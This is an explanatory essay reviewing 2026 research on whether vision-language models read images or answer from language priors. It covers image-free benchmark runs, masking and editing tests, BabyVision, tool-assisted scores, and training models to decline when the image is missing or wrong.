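Suppose a model has to say how many legs a peacock in a picture has. It can recognize the bird and recall that birds have two legs, or it can find the legs and count them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, describe a model's answer as a mixture of such routes. With only two routes, the probability of answer *A* is

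P(A) = w · P_memory(A) + (1 − w) · P_image(A),

where *w* is the probability that the model relies on memory. For an ordinary peacock, both routes lead to "two", so the model is right whatever the value of *w*. For an edited picture of a peacock with three legs, a model with *w* = 0.8 would be wrong about 80% of the time. Ordinary photographs therefore cannot show how much a model relies on its prior.

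Ordinary training may do little to lower *w*. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the lowest average loss a model can reach with the image *V* and without it. The difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

which is how much the image reduces the uncertainty about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, while a perfect reader has a loss of 0. If the answers were evenly split, ignoring the image would cost 0.69. The easier the questions are to guess, the less a model gains in training by using the image. Ordinary training sets also contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so nothing in them teaches a model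 to decline.

### Benchmarks without their images

The simplest test for a language prior is to remove the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reports two experiments that do this.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them to models with no image and no warning that it was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas license plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave confident answers 90% to 100% of the time.

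These models often do not detect that an image is missing, which is dangerous when an X-ray fails to upload. But the experiment does not show what they do when the image is there.

The other experiment addresses that question more directly. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six well-known benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average.

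Some of that is luck, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. The researchers published the number of correct answers for three of the benchmarks, which makes a correction possible. If *c* is the accuracy of random guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without images is

(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions in 30 academic subjects, with four options each. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, with five options each.

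| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

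The language prior is still substantial after the correction, but it accounts for much less than 70% to 80% of the models' success on these benchmarks. Two of the Gemini 3 Pro rows also conflict with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark. Some of the removed questions may not be answerable from text alone, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions.

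The remaining questions, which no model had answered correctly without an image, are more informative. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of those in MMMU-Pro correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.8%, so the images must have made a large difference. On MicroVQA, however, GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4%, which is below chance. Some of this fall comes from the selection, which leaves questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. But the same selection hardly lowered scores on MMMU-Pro, so the models probably read microscope images much less well than exam diagrams.

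With the images removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention it. This held in 23 of the 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro. Benchmark designers often use the first kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they probably miss some.

In the most extreme result, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. Because the text-only model was trained on the benchmark's own questions, its score is evidence that their wording contains patterns that help predict the answers, but not that the larger models ignore X-rays.

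### Different questions about the same images

The benchmarks in *Mirage* have fixed questions, so a high score without images could come from the way the questions are written. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, varied the wording and kept the pictures the same. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, with their original questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image:

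1. A harder version of the original question.
2. A question that combines several smaller questions about details of the image.
3. A question that combines the original with smaller questions from a longer chat.
4. A question written from the image alone.

Eleven models then answered all the questions, and another language model graded the answers. Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3% on the original questions but 35.9% on these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, dropped from 49.8% to 10.0%.

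That drop could simply mean that the new questions are harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers for the image-only questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds, so many of these questions must have been difficult even for the model that wrote them.

The test without images gives a clearer result. Singla and colleagues tested six of the smaller open models this way, and they answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly. Even on the original questions, the models' accuracy fell from 40–69% with images to 5–9% without them.

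The tests behind these figures differ from those in *Mirage* in both format and models, which may explain why the results seem incompatible. A model that picks from four or five options is often right by luck, and the options can give away the answer. A written answer is much harder to guess. Singla and colleagues did not run the larger commercial models without images, so their result doesn't show that those models would also fail.

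### Weakening the image step by step

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with several ways of reducing the information in an image without removing it entirely. The table shows accuracy on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Full image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | 75% random noise | No image |
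|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 86% | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 54% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 50% |

Without an image, accuracy falls to about chance, so the language prior alone is nearly useless on this test. But with three quarters of the picture blacked out, Qwen3-VL-32B keeps about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark does not require detailed vision. That seems right, but it is not a fault in the models, since a person who saw a quarter of a kitchen could also guess well whether it contained an oven.

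In a sharper test, the researchers took images that contained the object in question and blacked out exactly its pixels. Depending on the model, 67% to 94% of the answers were still "yes". This is hard to interpret because the black patch keeps the object's outline, which is fair evidence of what the object was. When a black rectangle covered both the object and its outline, the models still answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time.

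In the clearest version of the test, Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always "no". Qwen3-VL-4B still answered "yes" for 27% of these images, Gemma-3-12B for 50% and LLaVA-1.5-7B for 63%. The rest of the scene must have contributed to these errors, since the same models were at or near chance on POPE without an image. In such cases, a model uses the picture but relies on the wrong part of it, as classifiers do when the background misleads them.

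The models' confidence was more sensitive than their answers. Lan and colleagues measured

Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is positive when the model prefers "yes". Removing the object lowered Δ, but often not below zero, so the answer stayed the same. Most models also rarely used an "unknown" option when they had one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for about 80% of very noisy images, yet never when there was no image at all.

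### When memory overrides the picture

A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs may be unable to count legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from memory. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations by putting worked examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the correct answer. Examples don't change a model's weights, so they are unlikely to give it a visual skill it lacks, but they can make clear that the task is to count what is visible.

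The test covered leg counts, animal colors, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects. Some images matched the model's likely guess, and others, such as one of a diamond-shaped stop sign, conflicted with it. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples so copying the most common one would not help.

With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on the conflicting images and only 2.9 on the ordinary ones, where it was already close to perfect. A smaller version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the conflicting images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Overall accuracy also rose in four other model families. So in many of these cases, the model already had the visual ability to answer correctly, but its prior overrode it.

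The examples included both kinds of image, so they may also have primed the models for strange pictures. This would explain why both Qwen models became 6 to 7 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals. The method worked less well for models with 4 billion or 8 billion weights, and it could not make up for weak visual skills.

Singla and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-4B by rewarding correct answers, adjusting only its language layers and leaving the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy on questions from new sources rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on which of the four kinds of question the model had trained on. Part of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. The rest must come from better use of vectors the encoder already produced, as in the bird classifiers that improved when researchers retrained only the last layer.

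### BabyVision

General knowledge helps a model answer questions about peacocks and kitchens, but it is little use for finding the end of a tangled line. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of such tasks in January 2026. The benchmark has 388 questions of 22 types, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. About two thirds require the model to fill in an answer instead of choosing one.

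Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The best open model scored 22.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The table gives some of the results by task.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Find a way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
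| Count the cubes in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Match the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, with 20 children in each of four age groups. Most of the models did worse than the three-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

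The researchers blame a "verbalization bottleneck," in which the models turn the image into something like language before reasoning about it and lose the exact curve of a line. This fits the result of training an 8-billion-weight model on 1,400 similar puzzles, which raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9% but made it slightly worse at following lines and paths. Two other results fit less well. If words were the obstacle, a model that draws its answer should do better, but three image generators solved none of the mazes. In Zhang's test with squiggles, information about shape reached the language model, which failed to use it.

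### What running Python changes

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly. By late 2026, a public leaderboard listed results above 80% that laboratories had reported for their own models. For models that could run Python, it listed results above 95%, higher than the adult average.

A model's score with Python supports a different claim from its score without it. To solve a maze, the model can write a program that finds every corridor pixel connected to the entrance and then traces a path to the exit. To find identical figures, it can cut them out and compare them pixel by pixel. These answers cannot come from a language prior, because the program measures the image. The model still has to understand the puzzle well enough to choose the right measurement and notice when the program has gone wrong.

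But such a result no longer shows whether the encoder's vectors keep two lines apart where they cross, because the program separates them. A system that needs a custom program for each puzzle may also struggle with a tangle of real cables, where shadows and overlaps make the pixels hard to separate. Cropping and enlarging is a milder form of help that gives the encoder more patches for the same detail.

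The score above 80% without Python is therefore the better evidence that the models' own vision has improved. But the questions have been public since January, so later models may have trained on them or on similar puzzles. The small gain from 1,400 practice puzzles suggests that a little practice would not explain the whole rise, although a large laboratory could generate far more puzzles.

### GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models

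*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, late September 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested six models on 34 visual abilities, using 55 benchmarks that include BabyVision. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max. All six received the same images and instructions, and each used its strongest suitable reasoning setting. Where possible, the researchers compared the models with people or with systems built for a single task.

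GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on every ability in this table.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Next best | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| 3D reasoning and reasoning across views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic problems | 81.1 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
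| Finding a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues describe perception as strong in all six models. This holds for reading text, where GPT-6 Astra matched people (98.1 against 98.0) and the weakest model scored 93.8. On visual recognition, however, even the best model scored 22 points below people. Still, reaching human level in 2D spatial reasoning is a large change from January, when the best model got about half of BabyVision right.

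The results on 3D tasks are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra was within 5 points of people on questions about 3D layout, and 12 points ahead of the next model. It did worse when it had to produce measurements. Its depth estimation error was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for a specialized system. Its error in reconstructing a scene from several views was 2.3 times that of VGGT, the reconstruction system built on DINO weights. A model can often tell which of two objects is nearer without estimating their distances accurately.

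The main comparison did not test the models without images, so their scores on questions could include some guessing. Several of the other tasks largely rule out guessing. In object detection, a model has to draw a box around every object of a certain kind, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true one by at least half. A model cannot get the coordinates from the question, or from general knowledge when the scene is crowded. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 on this task, compared with 78.4 for a dedicated detector. It also scored 81.3 on outlining objects, compared with 77.0 for a specialized system. It must have read the objects' positions and outlines from the image. Not all six models showed this ability. Fable 5 scored 31.1 on detection and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 46.5.

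Longer reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra with 2D spatial questions and 3D boxes, at up to 13 times the cost of its lowest setting. Outside tools improved its counting, in which it pointed to each object before adding them up, and raised the cost by at most 20%. Consulting a separate depth system also helped it compare distances. As with Python, a score that includes such help measures the model and its tools together.

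The largest gap was in microscopy and pathology, where GPT-6 Astra scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialized system and 82.0 for people. In the pathology examples, it could find and outline cell nuclei but often named the wrong type. Still, it beat a strong earlier model on general questions about medical images, 86.0 to 81.5. The two results fit the finding in *Mirage* that models can answer many medical questions from the text.

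### Correct spatial answers with wrong reasons

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show whether they used the image. In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning models gave for yes/no questions about how objects are arranged, such as whether one is behind or to the left of another. The photographs come with scene graphs, which record the objects and their relations, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 could judge each step of the reasoning against them. It agreed with human reviewers about as often as they agreed with one another.

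The October 2026 study covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-4.1-9B, two sizes of InternVL3.5 and two of Qwen3-VL, along with fine-tuned versions of the Qwen models. For four models with at least 79% accuracy, more than 39% of the correct answers came with reasoning that the scene graph did not support.

The difference in accuracy between questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no" is simpler evidence of guessing. GPT-5.4 was right on 80% of the "yes" questions but only 59% of the "no" questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% and 67%. GLM-4.1-9B showed no such bias, with 80% and 83%. Since 63% of the answers in the test are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" would score 63%, only 9 points below GPT-5.4's overall accuracy of 72%.

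A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of whether it used the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote very short explanations, but a model may use visual information that it never mentions. In *Mirage*, models wrote convincing visual reasoning about images that did not exist.

Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-VL model on reasoning based on scene graphs raised its accuracy from 78.9% to 85.0% and lowered its share of unsupported correct answers to 22%. But its accuracy on "no" questions fell from 76% to 72% as it leaned more toward answering "yes".

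### Training a model to decline

If ordinary training never includes questions with missing images, one remedy is to add some. Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with each of four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline to answer. Before this stage, they trained the layer that connects the encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images.

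The researchers applied the method to ten open models, some of them several times with different random settings. Before training, the models answered as if they had proper evidence in 45% to 88% of the cases with a blank or wrong image, compared with 3% to 18% afterward. Errors with blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind as the correct one. But training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was fine. For one model, the share of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%, depending on the random settings.

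On a benchmark that the researchers had not used for training, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within a point of the original. The training therefore changed when the model answers, with no noticeable effect on how well it reads an image.

### Controls that separate reading from guessing

A model can score well with images and still answer many questions correctly without them. Suppose it answers 76 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 48 without them, roughly like GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. At least 28 of the 76 correct answers must then depend on the images. The other 48 could come from the images or from guessing. For example, a model that correctly guesses that an unseen cow is brown may still use the picture when it has one.

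A run without images therefore sets an upper limit on how much the prior could explain, but does not show how much the model relies on it. Benchmarks should still include such a run. The prompt should be exactly the same as in the normal test, because telling the model that the image is missing can lower its score. Benchmarks should also report the score for always giving the most common answer, which was 63% in SpatialChain.

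Replacing an image with another of the same kind is a stricter control than replacing it with a blank one. If a model gives the same answer when shown another patient's X-ray, it was probably not using the details of the first. This test works only if the correct answer differs between the two images.

Pairs of edited images can show whether a model reads the scene or guesses when it answers ordinary questions. One picture might show a child to the left of a cow, and an otherwise identical copy might show the child to the right. A model that always answers "left" is correct on half the pictures, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct, as in the visual anagram test. Random guessing would score 25%. The pairs should include both likely and unlikely scenes, so that a model cannot succeed by always expecting the unlikely one.

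Boxes, outlines and written answers are harder to guess than one of four options, and multiple-choice tests should shuffle the options. If the images are new or private, the model can't have seen the answers in training. Tests should report results with and without tools separately, since a program may be doing the visual work instead of the model.

Researchers could start with GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.0 in 2D spatial reasoning, repeating the test without images and then with images edited to change the correct answer. If the model did little better than chance without images and changed its answer for nearly every edited image, language priors could explain very little of the score. If it kept giving the original answers, part of its human-level score would come from relying on typical scenes and familiar questions.
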